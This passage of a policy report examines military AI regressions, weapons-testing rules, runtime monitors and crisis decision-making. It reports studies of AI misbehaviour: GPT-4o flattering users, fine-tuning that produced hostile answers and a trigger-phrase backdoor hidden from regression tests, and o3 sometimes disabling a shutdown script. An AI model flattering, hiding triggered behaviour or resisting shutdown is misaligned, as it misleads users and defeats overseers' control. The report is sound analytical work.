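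The best public evidence on regressions comes from commercial language models, because outsiders can test successive versions. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Its accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent, and the share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent.

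The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that this was a change in behavior, not a loss of ability. The March version had mostly guessed "prime" and the June version mostly "composite", and the study's first draft had tested only primes. Much of the code failed because the June version wrapped it in formatting marks that the researchers had not removed. The objection is sound, but such a change would still matter to a headquarters that feeds a model's answers into another program, because extra formatting marks can stop that program from working, however capable the model is.

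In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model that most ChatGPT users had, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company later explained that it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had also done well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it. None of the tests that decided the release measured flattery.

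A staff officer would find it harder to spot flattery from a model than a tractor it had misidentified, because a model that has become more agreeable will rate the commander's preferred plan more highly, and the commander is unlikely to complain. OpenAI could go back to the previous version of its model, but commanders cannot restore a crew's old habits that way.

Retraining a model on a narrow subject can change its behavior on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the user had not asked for and was not told about. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20 percent of selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security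 class. An auditor comparing the two datasets might easily have missed the difference, since the code was identical.

The researchers also trained a version that gave such answers only when the prompt contained a particular trigger phrase. It seemed normal otherwise, so regression tests that did not include the phrase would have missed this behavior.

Other work suggests that such effects are common but sometimes easy to reverse. Researchers at OpenAI restored an affected model by training it on a few hundred harmless examples. In a late 2025 follow-up to *Emergent Misalignment*, some of the same researchers trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to behave in other conversations as if it were living in the 19th century, for instance by naming the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. The data contained nothing malicious, so an auditor who screened it for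 harmful material would have passed it.

These experiments used small sets of unusual examples, and a supplier's ordinary updates are broader and better tested. The results are also less relevant to a missile's recognition network, which has no opinions to distort and is more likely to suffer a regression like the tractor one. But if a staff trains a model on its own service's reports, for example, the results are a reason to retest the whole model, not only how it handles reports.

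### What Directive 3000.09 requires after a change

The Department of Defense requires further testing of any change made to an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon after its initial operational tests, to ensure that critical safety features still work. This applies whichever purchasing route the program uses. Programs are to use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible.

The testing must also identify any new "operating states", the directive's term for variables that describe the system's status. A battery might have states for searching, tracking and launching, and rules for moving between them. Each new or revised state gets its own tests, and a change to the rules may require retesting the whole weapon. DOT&E directs the testing in both cases.

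This suits hand-coded software better than learned software. If engineers let the battery go from tracking to launching without an operator's approval, the change shows up as a new transition. If they retrain the network that labels the tracks, the battery still searches, tracks and launches by the same rules, but it may launch at different aircraft. Only the general requirement to test any change clearly covers this case, and the directive doesn't specify how much testing is enough.

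A weapon that needed senior officials' approval may need it again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. Nobody has published a threshold for when retrained weights meet this test. A program that retrains a recognizer every month could in good faith treat each version as a minor change, though after a year the network might be very different from the approved one. An examiner should ask testers to compare the current version with the approved version, not just with last month's.

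The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but not the testing requirements. A legislator's aide who learns of a waiver can therefore still ask for the test results.

### Weapons reviews and frequent updates

Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of modified weapons as well as new ones, though a retrained network may or may not count as a modification. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, distinguish three processes that people often call "review". A law-of-war review, which the United States has conducted as a matter of policy since 1974, considers whether a force could use the weapon lawfully. The senior review under the directive considers whether the weapon satisfies policy, and testing establishes what it can do.

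Wood and Hamilton argue that a supplier can produce the next version of a machine-learning system before testing of the current one is finished. A review that begins only when the weapon is ready for use is then out of date by the time it ends, and any defect it finds may affect every later version built on the one reviewed. Cutting paperwork would not solve this problem, because the testing itself takes the time.

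One proposal would have governments place legal and operational advisers inside defense companies, so that review runs alongside development. The Department of Defense (2025) also favors involving testers from the beginning, because continuously refined models need continuous evaluation. Early advice could prevent some rework. But under the proposal each company decides how much to consult its advisers, and a lawyer who has spent a year helping a company may find it harder to reject the result.

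Advisers do not reduce the number of trials needed either. By the rule of three, a version needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show a failure rate below 0.1 percent. If the supplier issues a new version every week, testers need 3,000 more trials each week, unless they can show that the earlier results still apply. The regressions in the recognizer's results show that it is risky to assume they do.

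### Pressure for faster adoption in 2026

The US government spent much of 2026 trying to shorten these processes. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, wrote that the president's June memorandum on military AI ordered a sweeping revision of the previous administration's guardrails. The White House called for a new version of Directive 3000.09 and for making the most advanced commercial models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". It gave agencies 120 days to change their purchasing rules so they could quickly bring in models from several suppliers.

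The same memorandum usefully requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier could not then replace the model behind a headquarters' software overnight, as commercial suppliers have sometimes done. But the government may approve changes too readily, especially if officials have orders to adopt the newest model. Switching to another company's model is also a bigger change than most updates, because the two models may share little training data and what a staff knows about the old model's faults may not apply to the new one.

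Weapons programs were under similar pressure. In October Hegseth issued a directive to speed up work on drone defenses, and a spokesperson said the task force in charge "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is also meant to address a purchasing system that has fallen behind the technology, according to Oliverio (2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*).

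*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes an instruction that took effect on September 8 and makes changes easier to trace. Software teams must record which AI models, versions and significant datasets they used to write or test code. A person must approve any AI-written change to a safety-critical function, and units must keep monitoring the performance of AI systems in use. The record resembles the header on a written directive. A weapon's own network needs a similar record, listing its date, version number, training data and approver.

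Few staff are available to check such records. In February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts, according to Oliverio's (2026) report on a GAO study, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

There is still a serious case for fast updates, because a force that keeps an outdated recognizer while it waits for a perfect test may lose soldiers whom an imperfect update would have saved. Officials who want faster updates would be more convincing if they also paid for faster testing, but the cuts to DOT&E did the opposite.

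### Whether freezing the model solves the problem

An owner could avoid regressions by never updating, but the inputs would still change as the enemy adapts. Wood and Hamilton write that armies in Ukraine adapt their software and electronic warfare within days. A test result describes one version of the weapon facing a particular enemy, so it can go out of date when either changes.

Under the directive, programs must watch for changes in the operating environment that call for more testing, even when the software hasn't changed, and a substantial change in the countermeasures officials expect can require a new senior review.

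Suppose a newly trained recognizer finds 90 percent of enemy vehicles, and new camouflage lowers that share by five percentage points a week. Engineers can retrain it on current images, but the enemy keeps adapting during testing, so a version tested for four weeks finds only 70 percent when it enters service. Suppose also that a four-week test misses a serious regression in 2 percent of updates, and a one-week test in 5 percent.

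| Approach over 12 weeks | Vehicles found | Chance of at least one serious regression |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the model | Falls from 90% to 30% | None |
| Update after four-week tests | Between 70% and 50% once the cycle is running | 1 − 0.98³ ≈ 6% |
| Update after one-week tests | Between 85% and 80% once the cycle is running | 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46% |

The fast cycle is more dangerous mainly because it has 12 updates instead of three. Even if a one-week test were as good as a four-week test, the chance of a serious regression would be about 22 percent. A commander might reasonably accept that risk on a front line with no civilians nearby and refuse it near an airport.

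The answer therefore depends on how quickly the enemy can change. A ship's defenses may face missile types that take years to develop, so leaving them unchanged for a year does little harm. In a war like Ukraine's, a drone's year-old recognition model may be nearly useless, and crews may then switch to something nobody has tested.

Owners can freeze the weapon's coded parts, such as the list of permitted targets and the outer limit on its actions, and update only the recognizer. They can keep the previous version ready to reinstall. They can also approve each version for one theater and a fixed period, such as 60 days, so that the approval lapses unless someone renews it based on recent evidence. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* gives a similar rule, that the department must reissue its directives within set periods,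 as one reason for the directive's 2023 revision. That revision came after ten years, which is far too long for a drone's recognizer.

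## Suspending a routine after a crisis has begun

An approval that lapses after 60 days lets owners withdraw a routine slowly. Once a crisis has begun, they may need to stop a running routine, or change one part of it, within hours or even seconds. Doing this is often harder than getting the authority to do it.

### August 1, 1914

Germany ordered mobilization on the afternoon of August 1, 1914. Its plan for a war against both Russia and France was to send seven of its eight armies west to defeat France first. Shortly after Kaiser Wilhelm II signed the order, a telegram arrived from the German ambassador in London, who believed Britain was offering to stay neutral, and to keep France neutral too, if Germany did not attack France. The Kaiser told the chief of the General Staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia.

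Moltke refused the Kaiser's request to send the whole army east. By his own account, he said that nobody could improvise the deployment of an army of millions. He said the plan had taken a year of work, and that troops sent east without one would arrive as a disorganized crowd of armed men with no supplies. He and the Kaiser agreed to deploy in the west as planned and move forces east afterwards. Moltke wrote this account in November 1914, after losing his post, so he had reason to make the plan sound impossible to change.

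The Kaiser stopped one part of the deployment. A division at Trier was about to enter Luxembourg to secure the railways there, and he had an aide order it to stay put, over Moltke's objections. Barbara Tuchman recounts in *The Guns of August* (1962) that an advance party had already taken a railway station inside Luxembourg, and that a second party arrived by car half an hour later to say there had been a mistake. Late that night the Kaiser learned from King George V that the British offer had been a misunderstanding, and he told Moltke to go ahead. German troops occupied Luxembourg the next day.

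### Whether the plan was unalterable

Hermann von Staabs, who had run the General Staff's railway department before the war, published a book in 1925 to prove Moltke wrong. He calculated that, with notice on August 1, the railways could have put four of the seven western armies in the east by August 15. Staabs knew the lines and the trains, so his timetable deserves some weight, but Moltke would have needed one that evening, without the years Staabs had to prepare his.

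A better argument against Moltke is that in 1913 he ended the staff's yearly updates of a second plan, for a deployment mainly against Russia, because he had concluded that France would join any such war. If he had continued the updates, the Kaiser could have chosen between two finished timetables. Moltke was therefore probably right that nobody could turn the army around that night, but his own earlier decision was a large part of the reason.

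Terence Zuber has argued that the "Schlieffen plan" for defeating France never existed as a fixed war plan, but other specialists reject this view. Either way, the deployment orders in force in 1914 sent seven armies west. Marc Trachtenberg has argued that the leaders of 1914 understood what their mobilization plans involved and did not lose control to them, and the halt at Trier gives his argument some support.

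The Kaiser had the same authority over the division as over the whole army. He could halt the division because its men only had to stay where they were. Sending the army east would have required new instructions for thousands of people, and nobody had written them. An examiner should therefore ask separately whether an owner can halt a routine, leave out part of it, or replace it with another. The US nuclear war plan of 1961, for instance, let a president withhold some strikes but not redirect the rest.

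### Partial changes to orders and to machines

People can often suspend one part of a written routine and keep the rest. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy and his advisers agreed that the Air Force would attack a Soviet missile site in Cuba if a missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane. When that happened on October 27, Kennedy held back the attack, while the naval blockade and the alert continued. But someone has to remember every part that might cause trouble. On the same day, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace on an air-sampling flight from Alaska that nobody had thought to cancel.

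Crews can also suspend one part of hand-coded software, as when an Aegis crew switches off a single doctrine statement, but a learned policy has no separate rule to remove. If the air-base battery with the learned score begins to endanger friendly aircraft, its crew can switch the score off. Engineers can retrain it, which takes time and may change how it treats other tracks, or they can add an outer limit, a simple rule that constrains the policy from outside.

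The crew may also be able to raise the cutoff, which affects every track. The battery launches when its score, 2*v* − 1.5*r* − 4*f*, is above 1. With a cutoff of 2, it would no longer fire on the friendly fighter that approaches at 295 meters per second and answers every query, because that aircraft's score cannot exceed 1.9. But a cruise missile flying at 250 meters per second would have to come within 20 kilometers before the battery launched, instead of about 27, so the crew would have about 27 fewer seconds to intercept it.

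A staff that uses a language model can rewrite the model's instructions in plain English, much as it would amend an order, but the model may not reliably follow the new instructions, including an instruction to stop. In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, including in 7 of 100 runs in which it was told to allow the shutdown. The tests were artificial, and o3 is now an old model. Still, a force can avoid the problem by putting the off switch where the model cannot reach it, such as in the network connection.

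### How an outer limit works

Aircraft engineers call this kind of protection runtime assurance, and machine-learning researchers often call the limit a shield. A monitor checks the situation and the policy's intended action at short intervals. When the situation nears the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable, a fallback action replaces the policy's choice.

In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha proposed letting a complex controller run a system while a simple, well-understood one is ready to take over. Engineers then don't have to verify the complex controller, provided that the switch comes early enough for the simple one to recover. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with a backup of this kind. Software compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map and, at the last safe moment, rolls the wings level and pulls up.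 The software would do the same if a neural network were flying. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a hard turn over Arizona.

Most of the engineering goes into deciding how early to switch to the fallback. Suppose a force wants to keep a drone inside a ten-kilometer square. The drone flies at 40 meters per second, and the fallback is to bank at 45 degrees and turn back. If the monitor waited until the drone reached the edge, the drone would cross it while turning. In the worst case, the drone is heading straight for the edge with the wind behind it. At a 45-degree bank, its turn radius is its speed squared divided by the acceleration of gravity, or 163 meters, and a quarter turn takes about 6.4 seconds.

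| What the margin has to cover | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Delay: 0.5 seconds between checks and 0.5 seconds to start the turn | 1 s × 40 m/s | 40 m |
| Forward movement during a quarter turn | 40² ÷ 9.81 | 163 m |
| Drift with a tailwind of 10 m/s | 7.4 s × 10 m/s | 74 m |
| Error in the drone's estimate of its position | Assumed | 50 m |
| Total | | 327 m |

The engineers would therefore set the boundary about 330 meters inside the edge. If they applied the full margin regardless of the drone's heading, the drone would lose about 13 percent of its area. They can recover most of that by having the monitor calculate the margin for the current heading, but this makes the monitor more complicated.

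A person can read this table, unlike the policy, and check every number in it without knowing anything about the network that steers the drone. Engineers can test the limit separately, and retraining the network cannot change it.

Engineers can also have a computer work out the boundary. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) starts from a formal statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of the surroundings. An algorithm finds every situation from which the shield can keep the system safe, whatever the modelled surroundings do. The shield then permits any action that keeps the system within those situations. It can either give the policy a list of safe actions or check the policy's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. The guarantee holds only if the model includes everything the real surroundings can do.

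### What an outer limit misses

An outer limit constrains only what its designers could describe. The drone in the square can still attack a tractor there, because a rule excluding tractors would need another recognizer to identify them. The limit is also only as accurate as its measurements. If jamming raises the error in the drone's position from 50 meters to 500, the drone could be as much as 450 meters outside the square while its monitor registers no violation.

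The outer limit suggested earlier for the air-defense battery, which forbids launches at tracks with two or more friendly replies, has the same weakness. It would protect a friendly fighter whose transponder worked, but it would probably not have saved the British Tornado in 2003, because that aircraft's transponder had probably failed.

Some limits avoid this problem because they don't depend on what the target is. A battery could require a new order after two launches in ten minutes. If a classifier error made it fire every 20 seconds and the crew took a minute to notice, the battery would fire two interceptors instead of three or four. The limit would prevent many more launches if the crew were slower. But in a massed attack, the battery would reach the limit at once, when the base needs more than two interceptors.

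The fallback can also be the wrong action. Turning back is safe over an empty field but may be unsafe with another drone close behind, and holding fire is dangerous when the track is a real missile. Two limits can conflict, for example if one prohibits the drone from leaving its square and another requires it to climb away from a hill just inside the edge. An enemy who works out where the boundary lies can trigger the fallback deliberately. A limit that often overrides the policy may put it in situations that were absent from its training, so engineers should test the two together, even though they can verify the limit by itself.

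### Reaction time and the human supervisor

For failures that no rule describes, forces usually rely on a person who watches the weapon and can stop it. The longer that person takes to notice a fault, understand it and act, the more harm the weapon can do. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in a paper for Congress that such supervision tends to become rubber-stamping in combat, because operators under time pressure are less likely to question a machine's recommendations. In the Tornado case, according to the paper, the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and the missile's impact.

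The second Patriot shootdown of a crewed aircraft, on April 2, 2003, shows how a partial suspension can fail. After the Tornado's loss, the Army kept the launchers on standby so that any launch would need a deliberate human step. But the system was still in automatic mode, so ordering the launchers to ready removed that step. The safeguard depended on the tactical director remembering this, and John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied Patriot for many years, concluded that the director who gave the order either did not know it or forgot it under pressure.

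Crews can practice suspending a routine. Trainers could put a false target into an exercise, time how long the crew takes to stop the engagement, and then have the crew restart the system. The measured time would cover every step, including reading the display, making the telephone call and arguing about whose decision it is. Crews would still be slower in a real attack, since no exercise fully reproduces one.

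### Lost communications

A supervisor who loses communications with an autonomous weapon can no longer stop it. For that reason, ARI considers lost communications the situation with the highest risk of unintended attacks and escalation. ARI also calls lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, because a weapon that has to wait for permission becomes useless once an enemy jams the link.

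In 1961, a written rule barred American bomber crews from crossing a set line without a further order. The rule is a precedent for designers who must choose in advance what a weapon does when its communications link fails. A bomber with a broken radio would return home, but an enemy could also stop the attack by blocking the order. Ballistic missiles had no such line, and nobody could recall one after launch.

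A drone can carry a similar rule that ends its permission to attack two minutes after its last contact with the operator. Armies in Ukraine adopted learned guidance to get past jamming, so they would hardly accept such a rule for the last few hundred meters of an attack on a target the operator has already picked. They could accept it more easily for a drone still searching for targets. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 made roughly this distinction by requiring that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms not select new targets by themselves after losing contact.

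### The cost of withdrawing a defense

Switching off a misbehaving defensive weapon can also endanger people, because the weapon protects them. Suppose the air-base battery shoots down 90 percent of incoming missiles and wrongly fires on 0.5 percent of friendly aircraft. The table gives the average results of switching it off for an hour.

| Traffic in that hour | Friendly aircraft saved | Additional missiles that get through |
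|---|---|---|
| 10 missiles, 40 friendly aircraft | 0.2 | 9 |
| 1 missile, 400 friendly aircraft | 2 | 0.9 |

The second row resembles the Iraq war of 2003, in which coalition aircraft vastly outnumbered Iraqi missiles. A commander who must decide at the start of the hour doesn't know which row applies, and may have only just learned that the battery is unreliable. An enemy might persuade the battery's owners to turn it off before an attack by making it look unreliable, for example by faking friendly replies.

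Short of switching the battery off, commanders can put it in manual mode, keep friendly aircraft out of its sector, or have a second battery with different software cover the base. All of these need preparation, as the Kaiser's eastern deployment did. A staff that plans to suspend its learned systems if they misbehave should have crews who can still do the work by hand. If it has cut those crews because the system made them unnecessary, it will have little practical ability to switch the system off, even though it has the authority.

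### The Senate committee's requirements

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its version of the fiscal year 2027 defense authorization bill, the annual bill that sets policy for the Pentagon. According to Arms Control Today, the weapons would have to allow supervision by human operators and include methods for intervention or termination, as well as fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. They would also have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind target selection. A central repository would collect reports of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

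The committee also wanted the weapons designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. That phrase came from Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot. According to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026), the provision would keep people involved in decisions to kill, in effect overriding the looser version of Directive 3000.09 that the White House ordered in June.

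That probably overstates its effect. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes the bill as barring lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive already uses this standard, which allows batteries that fire by themselves. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, as Arms Control Today noted. The bill would keep a future directive from dropping the standard but would leave it nearly as vague. The bill is firmer elsewhere. It would ban any use of AI or autonomy to decide on launching or detonating a nuclear weapon and, according to Bloomberg Law, any use of the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States.

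The practical requirements are more useful, though their effect would depend on how the Pentagon interpreted them. A switch could count as one of the "methods for termination" because it works in a quiet test, yet fail under jamming, unless the testers include jamming. A missile that has already launched may have no manual control to return to. For a hand-coded weapon, a record of the targeting logic is a list of active rules. A learned weapon can log its inputs and scores, but its logic is a file of weights, which would remain unreadable even if the law required a record of it. The incident repository may help most, since near misses are far more common than disasters and would give testers realistic cases they had not thought of.

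None of these provisions appears to have become law by early December 2026. The committee approved the bill 18 to 9 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). Kelly voted against it because of its cost and the war with Iran. In July, Senate Democrats blocked the bill on the floor, also over the war (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). The House passed its own version 216 to 212 on July 22, after agreeing to attach contested voter-identification rules before sending it to the Senate.

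The House text orders updates to the policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. An order to update a policy is weaker than a list of features that weapons must have. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared a House-passed bill with a committee draft. A week later, the Center for American Progress urged legislators to include strong AI rules in the final bill in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026).

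The provisions could still become law despite the delay. The last five defense authorization acts became law in the second half of December, and negotiators usually settle the final text shortly before then. A legislator's aide should therefore check whether the final version keeps the words "intervention or termination" and the incident repository, or replaces them with a request for a report.

### A five-second minimum for human decisions

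The requirements listed in Arms Control Today do not specify how much time a person must have to decide. ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal attack. Operational commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, and would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt.

ARI derives the five-second figure from research on how quickly people come to understand a changing scene. In less than about three seconds, people cannot form a minimally useful picture. Their understanding improves noticeably until about seven seconds, and more slowly after that. Five seconds falls near the low end of this range, and ARI presents it as a minimum. Operators would still need training, a display that shows why the machine recommends an attack, and commanders who expect them to question it.

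One of the two studies cited for the figure measured how much time drivers need to grasp a traffic scene. Locating other cars is easier than judging whether a vehicle is military, and drivers usually know what a normal road looks like. The paper also claims that when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, an operator cannot process and override a recommendation, so automatic and manual modes become practically the same. If so, a five-second window would also be too short.

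The exemptions exclude many of the cases that motivated the proposal. Patriot is a time-critical defensive system, so the rule would probably not have applied to either shootdown in 2003. The operator of a jammed drone cannot get five seconds, so the drone's commander would need a waiver. The rule would mainly cover attack drones with a working link, whose operators often already have much more than five seconds.

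A five-second window for each attack also doesn't guarantee that an operator spends five seconds on each decision. If 20 drones each propose a target within the same minute, an operator who considers them one at a time needs 100 seconds and can deal with only 12 in time. If all 20 windows run at once, the operator can comply with the law while properly reviewing only two or three targets. A useful rule would have to limit how many weapons one person supervises.

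Some errors would go unnoticed in a review window of any practical length. A missile attack on an Iranian school in early 2026 killed 175 people, mostly young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker, whom O'Shaughnessy and Oyer quote, blamed outdated information in an American targeting system, which still treated the school as part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. An officer who studied the system's recommendation for a full minute would have seen the same information. Witnesses told Congress at a September hearing that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

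For most offensive weapons, a five-second delay seems unlikely to lose battles. A truck moving at 15 meters per second covers 75 meters in that time, and a drone that is already tracking it can follow. The rule would therefore do little military harm, and its modest benefit would come mostly from its waivers. A commander who wanted a weapon to attack without a human decision would have to say so and tell Congress, which would create a record that does not exist now.

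Program offices can get a more useful number than a general one by timing their own crews. If trained operators take a median of 12 seconds to recognize and stop a false engagement, a display that gives them five seconds is inadequate, whether or not it is legal. Designers could show the target earlier, slow the weapon down, or have it prompt operators about fewer targets.

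## Rules or judgment in a crisis nobody foresaw

A display that shows the target earlier gives operators more time to decide. A separate question is how much they should decide themselves and how much their orders should specify in advance. Lawmakers face the same choice when they draft statutes, and legal scholars have analyzed it more carefully than most armies have.

### Deciding in advance or on the spot

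Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, classified legal commands by when their content is decided. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, has its content before anyone acts. Under a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, a court decides afterwards whether what a particular driver did was excessive. In the air-base battery example, the coded line that launches at tracks faster than 300 meters per second is a rule, and the written paragraph that lets crews fire when they have reason to believe an attack is imminent is a standard.

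Kaplow compared rules and standards largely by the work they require. Rules usually take more work to write, and standards take more work to apply. Suppose a staff needs 300 hours to write a rule that crews can apply in one minute, and 20 hours to write a standard that takes crews 30 minutes to apply each time. After about 580 uses, the rule takes less total time. On this reasoning, an army should write rules for daily business and standards for rare events, since most rules for rare events would never save enough time to justify writing them.

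The rarity of a crisis favors a standard, but the crew may not have 30 minutes to decide how to apply one, which favors a rule. Forces usually respond by writing rules for the rare events they can imagine, so the quality of those rules depends on how well their writers anticipated the crisis.

Another advantage of rules in Kaplow's analysis is that people are more likely to adjust their conduct to a rule when they can easily find out what it requires. A friendly pilot can't be sure what a frightened lieutenant will consider imminent, but a pilot who knows the battery's coded rule can slow to 280 meters per second on the way home and be sure that the battery will hold its fire.

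### The hijacking protocol of September 2001

On September 11, 2001, the FAA and NORAD, the US-Canadian command that defends North American airspace, had a written protocol for hijackings. According to the 9/11 Commission, the pilot would alert a controller by radio or by setting the aircraft's transponder to the code 7500. The controller would tell a supervisor, and the news would pass up to a hijack coordinator at FAA headquarters, who would ask the Pentagon's command center for a military escort. The command center would seek approval from the defense secretary's office, and the order would go down NORAD's chain of command. Fighters would then follow five miles behind the airliner and watch it, but the protocol made no provision for intercepting it.

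The protocol assumed that the airliner would be easy to identify, that there would be time to go through both chains of command, and that the hijackers would not use the aircraft as a missile. The Commission found it "unsuited in every respect" to the attack. The hijackers switched off the transponders on three of the four aircraft, so controllers had to search for raw radar echoes, which they did not normally display.

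The controller handling American Airlines Flight 11 lost contact with it at about 8:14 and followed the procedure for an aircraft with a dead radio. About ten minutes later he heard a hijacker telling the passengers to stay quiet. Managers at the FAA's Boston center reported the hijacking up the chain of command, as the protocol required, and headquarters knew by 8:32 but did not ask the Pentagon for an escort. At 8:34 the Boston managers began trying to reach the military directly, including a base at Atlantic City that no longer kept fighters on alert. At 8:38 they got through to NORAD's northeastern sector, whose commander phoned Major General Larry Arnold for permission to launch two F-15s. Arnold recalled telling him to "go ahead and scramble them, and we'll get authorities later."

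The order to take off came at 8:46, as Flight 11 struck the North Tower of the World Trade Center. The military had received nine minutes' notice, the most it got for any of the four hijackings, and only because people in Boston bypassed the protocol.

A faster departure from the protocol would probably not have saved the towers. If the order had gone out at 8:38, the jets would have reached New York at about 8:58, after the first crash and five minutes before the second. They took off seven minutes after their actual order, and flying the 153 miles to New York at 700 miles per hour would have taken 13 more. But the northeastern sector did not learn of the second hijacking until 9:03, as that airliner hit the South Tower. The pilots would have had no known target, and only the president or the defense secretary could order them to shoot down an airliner.

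Improvisation also caused trouble. When the sector launched fighters from Langley, Virginia, to protect Washington, the scramble order included no target location, and a generic flight plan sent the jets east over the sea. Fighters from Andrews Air Force Base later flew over Washington with permission to fire at their pilots' discretion. Their wing had arranged this with the Secret Service, outside the military chain of command, while the Langley pilots, also over the city, had no such permission. Some people may not have known the protocol well enough to realize they were departing from it.

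Passengers were the quickest to revise a routine on September 11, 2001. Airlines had trained their crews to cooperate with hijackers because they assumed hijackers wanted to land and bargain. Passengers on United Airlines Flight 93 learned by telephone what had happened in New York, and by one caller's account they voted on whether to rush the cockpit. They attacked at 9:57. The hijackers crashed the aircraft in Pennsylvania, about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington.

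Anyone could have found the flaw in the protocol beforehand by asking what would happen if the hijackers kept quiet and meant to crash. NORAD had held exercises about terrorists using aircraft as weapons, but its planners assumed that the flights would come from abroad, which gave the defenders time to identify them. *Improvising a Homeland Defense*, an early staff account from the 9/11 Commission, describes the response to the attacks as a hurried defense by officials who had never trained for such a situation. Carl Kaysen's method of following one awkward event through the whole nuclear plan would have worked here too, and would have taken perhaps an afternoon.

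### Stanislav Petrov's report

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, computers at a Soviet early-warning center near Moscow indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had instructions to base his report on the computer readouts. He telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he said he had thought the odds were even that the alarm was false and had never been certain. When nothing had happened twenty-three minutes later, he knew he had been right. The usual explanation is that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the glare of missile engines.

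Petrov's reasons vary between accounts. He told the BBC that the alert seemed suspiciously strong because it had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks almost at once. He also said that radar operators saw no missiles. Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, adds that his training had led him to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack, not a handful. He kept silent for ten years before the story came out, so he may have remembered some of his reasoning as clearer than it was.

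The Soviet Union would not have retaliated if Petrov had passed on the alarm as real, contrary to the popular version of the story. Pavel Podvig, a researcher at UNIDIR who specializes in Russian nuclear forces, told Korducki that nobody would have launched anything on that information. The alert went up the chain automatically, and several higher command centers would have examined it. At most, the leadership would have issued a preliminary command that enabled the system to transmit a launch order. The order itself would have come only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig still thinks Petrov showed courage, because the Soviet military was proud of its computers and Petrov could not know how his superiors would react.

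The Petrov incident is weaker evidence for human judgment than it first appears, because there was a written safeguard beyond his own decision. It is also a selected case, as people remember Petrov because he was right. The crew of the Vincennes used its judgment under pressure too, and shot down an airliner.

Some of Petrov's judgment could have gone into a rule. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an American attack on any given night was 1 in 10,000, and the chance of a false alarm like this one was 1 in 1,000. An alarm would then be ten times as likely to be false as real. If only one real attack in 50 would start with just a handful of missiles, the odds that the alarm was false rise to 500 to 1. A rule could have required duty officers to treat a handful of missiles without radar confirmation as unconfirmed. Nobody had written one, perhaps because an enemy who learned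 of it could open an attack with a handful of missiles aimed at Moscow.

Petrov also thought that a different officer would have reported an attack. He said he was the only one on his team with a civilian education and that "they were lucky it was me on shift that night." If he was right, the center's response to the same alarm depended on who was on duty, and a general could not have predicted it by reading the center's instructions.

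### Learned judgment as a third option

A frozen learned policy combines the drawbacks of rules and standards. Like a rule, it gets its content before the crisis, when training sets its weights. But a friendly pilot cannot look up what it will do and adjust, so it lacks a rule's main benefit to other people. Kaplow separated the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex commands. On his terms, a large network is closest to a very complex rule that nobody can consult.

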